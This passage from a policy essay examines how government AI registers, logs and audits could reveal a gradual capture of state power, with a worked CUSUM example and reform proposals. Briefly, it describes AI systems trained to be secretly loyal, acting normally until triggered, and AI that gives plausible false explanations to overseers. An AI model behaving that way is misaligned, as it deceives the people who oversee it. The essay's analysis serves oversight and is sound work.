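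An honest agency that registers a system is probably also more likely to describe it well and keep the entry current, so simply multiplying the probabilities of these steps may underestimate how well a register reveals ordinary mistakes. Judging a register by its successes with honest agencies is therefore risky, because this pattern is least likely to hold for the captor's systems.

### How to notice a slow change

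Even with an honest register, the disappearance of human decision-makers would be hard to see if it happened gradually. Suppose that a benefits office makes 20% of its decisions without human review, and that this share rises by one percentage point a month. No single month would alarm anyone. Factories have a similar problem when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment, and one method they use to detect it is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

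S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the share of decisions without review in month t, and m is the normal share, 20%. The allowance k, set at 1.5 percentage points, stops small fluctuations from adding up. S_t is a running total that starts at zero and never falls below it. The office investigates when S_t exceeds an alarm level, set at 15.

In month 7, for example, the share is 27% and the previous total is 12.5, so the new total is 12.5 + 27 − 20 − 1.5 = 18. The table shows this case and a slower one, in which the share rises by half a point a month. Neither case includes random variation.

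| Month | Share, rising 1 point a month | Total | Share, rising 0.5 points a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0 | 20.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.5 | 21% | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 2 | 21.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 24% | 4.5 | 22% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25% | 8 | 22.5% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 26% | 12.5 | 23% | 3 |
| 7 | 27% | **18, alarm** | 23.5% | 5 |
| 8 | | | 24% | 7.5 |
| 9 | | | 24.5% | 10.5 |
| 10 | | | 25% | 14 |
| 11 | | | 25.5% | **18, alarm** |

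The slower change delays the alarm by only four months, because the method keeps a running total of how far the share has moved from 20%. A brief disturbance has less effect. If staff illness pushed the share to 30% for one month, the total would rise to 8.5 and then fall back to zero over the next six months.

An office that compared each month only with the one before would never get an alarm, even after 80 months, when it would be making every decision without human review. The monthly rise of one point is smaller than the allowance of 1.5, so the total would stay at zero. Restarting the test every six months with the current share as the new normal would be almost as bad, because the total would never exceed 12.5.

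Real figures fluctuate, so the alarm might come earlier or later, and sometimes it would be false. A higher alarm level would reduce the false alarms but delay the real ones. A true alarm may also have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of staff. Suppose one office in 100 is undergoing capture and sets off the alarm, and 20 of the other 99 set it off because they are saving money. Only one of the 21 alarms would then indicate capture, though the other 20 offices might still owe the public an explanation.

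### What registers and short-lived logs do to the test

Many registers could not supply the numbers for this test. If a register only recorded whether a human was involved, the office could truthfully enter "yes" while the share of decisions made without review rose from 20% to 99%. That entry would stay true until the share reached 100%, which would take 80 months at one point a month, or more than 13 years at half a point a month.

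A yes/no answer can also leave unclear which question the agency was answering. To compare registers, Das and Guha combined fields for "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision". This was reasonable for their purpose, and they kept the original wording. But the three questions are different, since an official who is able to intervene in every case may never do so.

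British records contain more, since the template has fields for human review and for how often the department uses the tool, such as the number of decisions a month. But a reader still learns only the total number of decisions, not how many a person reviewed. The fictional council in the guidance says it counts how often staff override the algorithm and how many appeals succeed, but it leaves the figures out of its record, so only the council could run a test of this kind, not its residents.

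An annual figure would be much better than a yes/no answer, but it would be slow. If the office published the share of decisions made without review each December and used the same settings, the total would be 10.5 after the first year and 33 after the second. The alarm would come in month 24 instead of month 7, and the share would have reached 44% by month 24.

Logs could supply monthly figures if they recorded whether someone had reviewed each decision. But if the office deletes the logs after six months, an auditor who arrives later has only six monthly shares to work with. If she doesn't know what was normal before then, she has to treat the oldest share as normal. Her total then reaches only 8 if the share rises by one point a month, and 1.5 if it rises by half a point, so she gets no alarm however long the change has been going on.

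The problem is the lost starting figure. If someone had written down the original 20%, she would need only the latest six months of logs, and the alarm would still come in month 7 or month 11.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that records should let people review both individual decisions and the whole process. The benefits office shows why neither kind of review can replace the other. If every decision it made without a human were correct, a court reviewing one claim would find nothing wrong. An auditor looking only at monthly totals would not notice that officials were approving each recommendation within two seconds. If the log counted those approvals as reviews, the recorded share of decisions made without a human would never rise.

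### Would modest obstacles deter anyone?

These records could help prevent a capture of the state without exposing every attempt. Forethought argued in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. Removing easy opportunities might therefore prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get around the safeguards.

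Forethought made this argument about measures that make a coup harder to carry out, such as rules for AI models and protections against tampering. A register can make discovery more likely but can't block anyone's actions, so the argument applies to registers only if officials expect someone to ask questions.

Having to publish these records would probably deter some officials, perhaps those who were only tempted to misuse a tool. In a British department, a named official maps the tools that need a record, and several other people help to write or clear each one. An official who wanted to use the benefit check against protesters would have to deceive these people, recruit them or avoid telling them. Each choice carries some risk, and a false entry could later be evidence that the official knew the new use was improper.

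Forethought also argues that people can defend safeguards once they exist. Removing a transparency measure may harm other powerful people, who can resist, and a safeguard that imposes little burden is harder to abolish in the name of efficiency. A British record takes only a few hours to write, so a minister could not easily blame it for delays. But in 2025 Parliament removed the duty to record a reason for police searches, partly to save officers' time, so a light burden is not much protection.

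Logs can also reveal misuse that is visible only across many sessions. One request for a summary of a protest group's public statements might be ordinary police work, but 400 requests about every group that opposes the government would look very different. Forethought advises AI developers to review logs for such patterns, and the same reasoning applies to government agencies. The search log from Danville, Illinois, showed how much outsiders can learn from a list of individual searches.

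There is also some evidence that people read registers to look for trends. The US government published the 2025 release of its AI inventory on 14 April 2026. Two months later, in the Guardian article *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote that the list had grown by 70% since the last year of the Biden administration and pointed out plans to hand sensitive government functions over to AI. Because the inventory includes plans, critics could object to some uses before they began. The growth may partly reflect better reporting, though, and a longer list doesn't show that anyone has gained improper control.

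### Lawful steps, exempt domains and entries by the captor

These records may do little against a captor who does not need to hide. In Forethought's scenario of a popular president with loyal AI systems, everyone can see what is happening, but the courts allow it under pressure from him. Even a perfect register would add very little, because the public already has the information but lacks the power to stop him. Better records could give opponents evidence earlier, while the courts were still independent, but each step might be lawful at that point.

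The exemptions and secrecy rules also apply where someone trying to capture the state would most want them, in policing, border control and national security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology points out that all chief constables have signed a covenant on using AI, but a promise of good conduct gives outsiders no records to compare from one year to the next.

Advice to politicians is a less obvious gap. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue and politicians appear to make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Because the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* leaves out most such uses, a minister could come to depend on one company's AI for most of his decisions without any department having to publish a record of it.

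The people capturing a department may also write its register entries. Many people help with a British record, but they are a safeguard only while they are independent of whoever is misusing the tool. A minister who controlled the department could appoint the official who maps its tools, and might be the person who approves a sensitive record. Agencies know their own systems best, so letting them describe those systems makes sense while they cooperate, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the people they may need to investigate.

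Some forms of capture might leave no sign in an AI system's ordinary behaviour. Forethought warns that someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person. The system would do its normal work until that person gave it an order, so its log could show only correct decisions for years. Forethought wants independent auditors to look for such loyalties by examining the model's internal workings and training data, which neither a register nor an ordinary log contains. It considers today's attempts to train deceptive systems basic and easy to discover, so the concern is mainly about more advanced AI.

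### Who is trying to take control?

Which side is more convincing depends on who is capturing the state. The records should work best against a small group inside an otherwise honest government, such as a police unit or a few senior officials in one agency. Colleagues would still write honest entries, auditors could demand the logs, and courts and ministers would have reasons to act. The deterrence argument is also strongest here, because these people would have a lot to lose if someone reported them.

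If a supplier were gradually capturing state functions, these records would reveal only some of it. The agency writes the register entry and can name the supplier, so outsiders could see the supplier winning more contracts. But the entry may be in the supplier's own words, and the supplier may hold the only log of the system's activity.

The records would be weakest against the head of a government, who could influence the exemptions, the regulators and the budget for oversight, and might persuade parliament to change the law. An opportunistic leader who inherited a working system of outside checks might never attempt a capture, but might drift into one without them. Having to file records would not deter a leader who was determined to go ahead.

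In the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, nobody is seeking power, so there would be nobody to deter, but also nobody falsifying entries or choosing what to hide. Honest agencies could report each year that their staff were reviewing fewer decisions, and outsiders could follow the trend if the registers asked for figures. Registers might therefore be more useful against this accidental process than against deliberate capture, though their supporters might expect the opposite.

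Registers alone seem unlikely to reveal a gradual capture of state functions. Existing rules and the fields missing from the registers support this view, while the argument that registers would deter capture relies on a plausible guess about how officials think. Logs are more promising because they have exposed misuse before, but the AI Act does not guarantee that an independent reader will have access to them for long enough.

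A register that shows nothing alarming is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a citizen believes there is a 10% chance that a capture is under way, and that the register would have a 1.35% chance of revealing it and would never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing alarming in the register, she should lower her estimate only from 10% to about 9.9%. Even with a 24% chance of detection, she should lower it only to about 7.8%.

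## What changes would make the records better at revealing capture?

The cheapest improvements are to the public registers. If a register included dated versions of every entry and a few more figures from agencies, outsiders could follow five of the six signs of capture over several years where agencies reported honestly. Selective enforcement would still be hard to see. Revealing it takes detailed logs and independent people with the right to read them, which usually requires a new law.

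| Proposal | Signs it could help to expose | Who would have to agree | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log all government AI use and preserve the logs | New purposes, selective enforcement | Congress | Protecting the logs from spies and misuse |
| Send automatic warnings to a court or committee | New purposes, selective enforcement | Congress | Staff to check false alarms |
| Hire more auditors for secret systems | Loss of human decision-makers, control by fewer people | Congress | Specialists with security clearance |
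| Keep dated versions of register entries | New purposes, new suppliers | The body that runs the register | Minor software changes |
| Add fields on control, review, data links and suppliers | All except new purposes and selective enforcement | The ministry that designs the form | A few hours per entry each year |
| Let legislators read non-public entries | New purposes, joined data and dependence on suppliers in policing | Parliament or the EU | Secure handling |
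| Keep monthly totals permanently | Loss of human decision-makers, some selective enforcement | The agency, or parliament if it refuses | Very little |
| Use AI to read the logs | New purposes, selective enforcement | Whoever controls the logs | Computing, and checking the AI's mistakes |

### Log everything and keep the logs

In its 2026 policy post, Forethought proposes that American agencies log all their use of AI and that these logs count as federal records. An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, so officials could not simply delete an embarrassing log.

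Current policy gives most logs no such protection. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026), an agency does not create a federal record merely by using an AI platform or by logging its employees' activity on it. The log becomes a record if, for example, the agency copies it and uses it to investigate an employee. Each agency mainly decides for itself what counts as a record.

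A log gains protection after someone has become suspicious, but an investigator looking for a gradual capture would need the entries from before that. Some AI products also let users switch their own logs on and off, and the National Archives treats a log that an employee keeps purely for convenience as a personal file. Individual decisions are better protected, because a result that an agency saves and uses for official business is probably a record. But if an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, and not for legal or financial reasons, it may destroy the record as soon as it is no longer useful.

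The National Archives could interpret the existing law more strictly, but a general duty to create logs would need an act of Congress. Forethought thinks the best route is the annual defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass them and members can more easily attach new rules to them. It also expects more interest in oversight if the president's opponents control Congress, or after a scandal. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for instance, followed a Senate committee's investigation of abuses by the intelligence agencies.

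Government contracts are another obstacle, because they often require "zero data retention", meaning the supplier keeps none of the questions or answers. Agencies have good reason to require this, since an intelligence officer's questions can reveal what the agency is investigating. But the supplier then cannot look for suspicious patterns, and if the agency doesn't save the data either, no log exists.

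The two aims are compatible if the supplier sends each entry to government-controlled storage before deleting its own copy. Storage is cheap. If an agency made a million requests a day and each entry took up 10 kilobytes, a year's log would be about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Protecting that disk would cost far more, because it would contain much of what the agency knows and is trying to find out.

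### Warnings and auditors

Forethought also wants software to report suspicious AI behaviour automatically to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises Section 702, so the agency's managers could not suppress a warning. For example, the software might report anyone who asked an AI system to profile more than 20 members of the same political group in a week.

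False alarms would take up a lot of staff time. If the software checked a million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the committee would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. If each person could check 40 a day, it would need 25 people just to dismiss them. A narrower rule would reduce the work but also miss more misuse, and anyone who knew the rule could stay just below its limit. A court seems less suited to this work than a committee, since judges mostly rule on cases that others bring to them.

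Forethought proposes giving the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive on behalf of Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. Auditors could ask how many people control a system or whether anyone still reviews its output, even where no public register applies. They could also discover activity that no log contains, as the Justice Department's lawyers did when they watched FBI staff at work. Forethought would also let more whistleblowers in national security speak to Congress, and they too could reveal unlogged activity.

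Forethought acknowledges that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI and weaken a democracy against foreign rivals. Logging and later audits should slow adoption less than requiring approval before each use.

### Dated versions of register entries

Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a German national register includes what she calls "bitemporal historization". Peljto and colleagues describe this as time-stamping and keeping versions of all the register's data. In database design, "bitemporal" normally means that each fact has two dates, one for when it became true and one for when someone entered it. For the invented housing benefit check, the history of one field might be:

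| Purpose | True from | Entered in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors in benefit applications | 1 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| Find errors in benefit applications and requests for permits | 1 March 2027 | 20 September 2027 |

A reader could see that the city gave the system a new purpose in March 2027 and did not report it for more than six months. The city could lie about when the purpose changed, but the register's software would add the reporting date, so the city could not backdate the entry unless it also controlled the register.

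Britain already keeps dated copies, so this is clearly affordable. Germany would find it harder because it has no binding national register to improve. Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta (2025) argue in *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland* that such a register needs a statute, and that the federal parliament currently lacks the power to create a register covering both the federal government and the states. They therefore recommend amending the constitution, which takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. They saw an opportunity in the 2025 coalition agreement, which planned a constitutional amendment on digital administration.

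### New fields

The registers could also ask for the information that would reveal the other signs. The housing benefit check's entry for one quarter might then include:

| New field | Entry for January to March | Sign it would help to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Control of settings | Four people in the department and one at the supplier; two changes, both approved by a second person | Fewer people can change the system |
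| Decisions without human review | 2,310 of 11,000 (21%) | Human decision-makers disappear |
| Data links | Tax office, since 2024; no links to police or schools | Agencies join their data |
| Supplier | The company and the AI model it builds on; contract ends in 2029; the city can export its data and logs | The state depends on one supplier |

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) proposes a more detailed version of this for American agencies. His "Model and System Dossier" would record who may authorise changes, whether people review every output or only some, and whether they ever use their discretion. It would also contain a change log and the contract terms on audits and switching suppliers. Agencies would have to include the dossier in the official record of a decision, so someone challenging the decision in court could object to gaps in the dossier.

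Caputo would also require an agency to give notice when an update changed a system's results by more than a limit set in advance. Lowering the benefit check's threshold from 0.70 to 0.55 would probably require notice. But an official could lower it by 0.01 a month and stay within the limit each time. The rule would work against gradual change only if the agency had to compare each new version with the last one it had announced, not the previous month's.

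The share of decisions made without review also needs a clear definition, so that agencies can't count two-second approvals as reviews. Caputo suggests checking how fast officials work and how often they reject the system's advice. An official who never rejects it, or seems to reject it at random, probably isn't really reviewing the decisions.

For most registers, the ministry that designs the form could add these fields on its own. The EU would probably have to amend the AI Act to do so. If each quarterly update took one hour, the Dutch register's 694 high-risk systems and impactful algorithms would need 2,776 hours of staff time a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. This assumes that the figures come straight from a log. Counting decisions by hand would take much longer.

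Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues would oppose some of these fields. They argue that a register should not be used to keep statistics on AI use or to police how agencies use AI internally, because the extra work and detail would make it less transparent. That is a fair concern about the page citizens read, but the figures could go in a separate file for auditors and journalists.

Adding a field also doesn't help when a system is never registered or an agency leaves the field blank. Das and Guha treat registering a system and filling in its fields as separate layers of visibility, each of which can fail. Peljto and colleagues report that Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana surveyed 34 European registers and recommended that agencies explain why information is missing.

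### Permanent totals and non-public entries

An agency that deletes its logs after six months could still keep the monthly totals. Helsinki already does something similar with its parking chatbot. Ten years of monthly figures on 20 measures would be only 2,400 numbers. They would contain no personal data as long as no group was so small that a total identified someone. An auditor could then see how the share of unreviewed decisions had changed since the system began.

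Totals by district could even help reveal selective enforcement. Poverty may explain why a benefits office investigates one district more than another, but poverty rarely jumps in the month after an election, so it probably wouldn't explain a sudden rise in investigations then. Nobody can recount the totals once the agency deletes the logs, so an outside auditor should check a sample of months before that happens.

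Records of secret systems could be opened to legislators instead of the public. The EU will keep entries on policing and migration in a non-public part of its database, which legislators cannot read. Forethought notes that legislatures often lack both the access and the capacity to oversee such uses. The EU could give parliamentary committees access by amending the AI Act, or a national parliament could require its own police to send it copies of their entries.

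Committee members would need a secure place to read the entries and staff who understood them. They might be forbidden to talk about anything alarming they found. If the governing party controlled the committee, opposition members would need their own right of access, since the government's supporters have less reason to look. A much easier first step would be to publish the number of entries each agency withholds. Neither Britain's policy nor the Dutch ministries' letters to parliament reliably provide this figure.

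### Would AI make the state easier to scrutinise?

Most of these proposals produce more material than people can read. Caputo argues that AI could solve this problem and a much older one, which is that outsiders struggle to understand expert agencies. In 1887 Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways because judges and legislators could not keep up with the technology. Since then, he argues, agencies have needed more and more expertise, and each gain has made them harder to understand. Courts responded by checking whether agencies had followed the right procedure, which produced still more paperwork. The government recently spent three years revising one number in an air-quality standard, handling 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction.

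Caputo calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand its decisions and identify who is responsible for them. AI could make this much easier. A legislator's staff could ask an AI system which assumptions an agency used in an estimate, and one AI system could check every decision that another made, whereas human auditors can check only a sample. Correcting errors might be easier too. If a court overrules one of a thousand human examiners, the others may carry on as before, but a correction to a shared program affects every later case.

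This argument is persuasive about the work of reading the records. Reporters could search the Danville log for revealing words, but an AI system could also look for officers who gave a bland reason for searching for the cars of everyone at the same meeting. But neither people nor AI systems can find an event that the log omits.

Caputo's argument depends on oversight coming to require less effort relative to the complexity of government. He accepts that his proposal fails if the effort of auditing AI systems rises in proportion to their complexity. Nobody has the figures yet, but assumed ones can illustrate the difference. The 2025 American inventory lists 445 high-impact uses of AI. Suppose each changes significantly twice a year and each change requires a 400-hour audit. The audits would take 356,000 hours a year, which is work for about 200 full-time auditors. If auditors could reuse most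 of their earlier work and needed only 40 hours for each update, about 20 people would be enough. Caputo expects this kind of saving because checking work generally takes less effort than producing it.

Caputo's argument is weaker on who controls the auditors. He wants courts to presume that the technical side of a decision is reasonable if the agency has passed an audit against set standards. This would reward honest agencies for testing their systems, but a captor who controlled the auditors could use the same presumption to protect its decisions in court. Caputo suggests audit units inside agencies, inspectors general, the GAO, and a central reviewer that might sit in the White House budget office. Of these, only the GAO belongs to Congress. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of Congress's power to protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president, so a new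 auditor inside the executive would have little protection from being fired.

The AI system that reads the records could mislead overseers. Caputo warns that a model can give a plausible explanation unrelated to the real reason for a decision, and that an agency could design its public chatbot to favour the agency's position. He recommends checking the model's output against the documents. Overseers would also be wise to run their own system, preferably from a different supplier than the agency's.

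Caputo does not claim that any of this would make legislators want to oversee the government. He treats understanding as a precondition for accountability, but it was not enough in South Africa, where officials understood the Guptas' payments well before anyone with power acted on them.

### What has become law?

None of these proposals seems to have become law in the United States or Germany in 2025 or 2026. A tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists only one AI bill that had been enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The tracker covers only selected topics, so a larger law could still contain a relevant clause.

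A related bill would require federal agencies to use the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8819 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), it was introduced in the House on 14 May and went to the science committee. Judging by its title, the bill concerns risk management, not logs or public records.

In Germany, the government's bill to implement the AI Act gave campaigners an opportunity to push for a register. In March, Sombetzki's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (2026) asked parliament to create a mandatory one for federal authorities. AlgorithmWatch was still lobbying for a national register in July, according to *Einführung eines umfassenden KI-Transparenzregisters* (Lobbyregister, 2024), an entry in parliament's public record of lobbying.

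### Objections to better records

Detailed logs can help a captor, who could use them to find disobedient officials. To prevent this, the agency could replace the names in a log with numbers and give the key matching numbers to names to a court or audit office. An investigator would see that account 4471 had rejected the system's advice 60 times, but would need permission to learn whose account it was. The agency could also record who reads the log. These safeguards would slow honest investigations, and they would fail if the captor controlled the key. This is a good reason to begin with monthly totals, which reveal a trend without naming anyone.

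Disclosure can also help people cheat, but the proposed fields don't require the city to publish the benefit check's threshold. An applicant gains nothing from knowing that five people can change the threshold or that nobody reviews 21% of decisions. Where a court needs the secret details, Caputo would let it examine them in confidence. Officials are more likely than applicants to manipulate the new figures. If an agency set a target for rejecting the system's advice, staff could meet it by rejecting the advice in a few random cases. Auditors would therefore have to read some of the cases in which staff rejected the advice, whatever the totals.

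Small public bodies may lack the staff for any of this. The Dutch municipality that used Avola could not complete even one assessment properly. Caputo would require less documentation for systems with lower stakes, but a small town's benefits system can affect a family as seriously as a city's. Sharing the work would be better. If 50 municipalities used the same product, its supplier could program the monthly count once. One auditor could then test it for all of them, so they would not have to rely on the supplier's account of its own product.

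The hardest objection to answer is that a government bent on capture can abolish the duty. Forethought notes that American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. Britain's transparency standard is also only a policy. A statute is harder to remove, but a government with a majority can still repeal it. Even the German constitutional amendment would mainly give the federal parliament the power to create a register, and a later parliament could abolish the register by an ordinary vote.

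EU law offers more protection because no single government can repeal it, though national authorities do most of the enforcement and the EU has already postponed the logging rules. A captor might also prefer to leave a law in place and interpret it narrowly or cut the auditors' budget, because this attracts less attention than repeal. Regular publication is some defence against these tactics. If a register had published the share of unreviewed decisions every month for six years and marked late figures as overdue, readers would notice when the figures stopped. The government could not alter or delete copies of earlier figures held by libraries and newsrooms.
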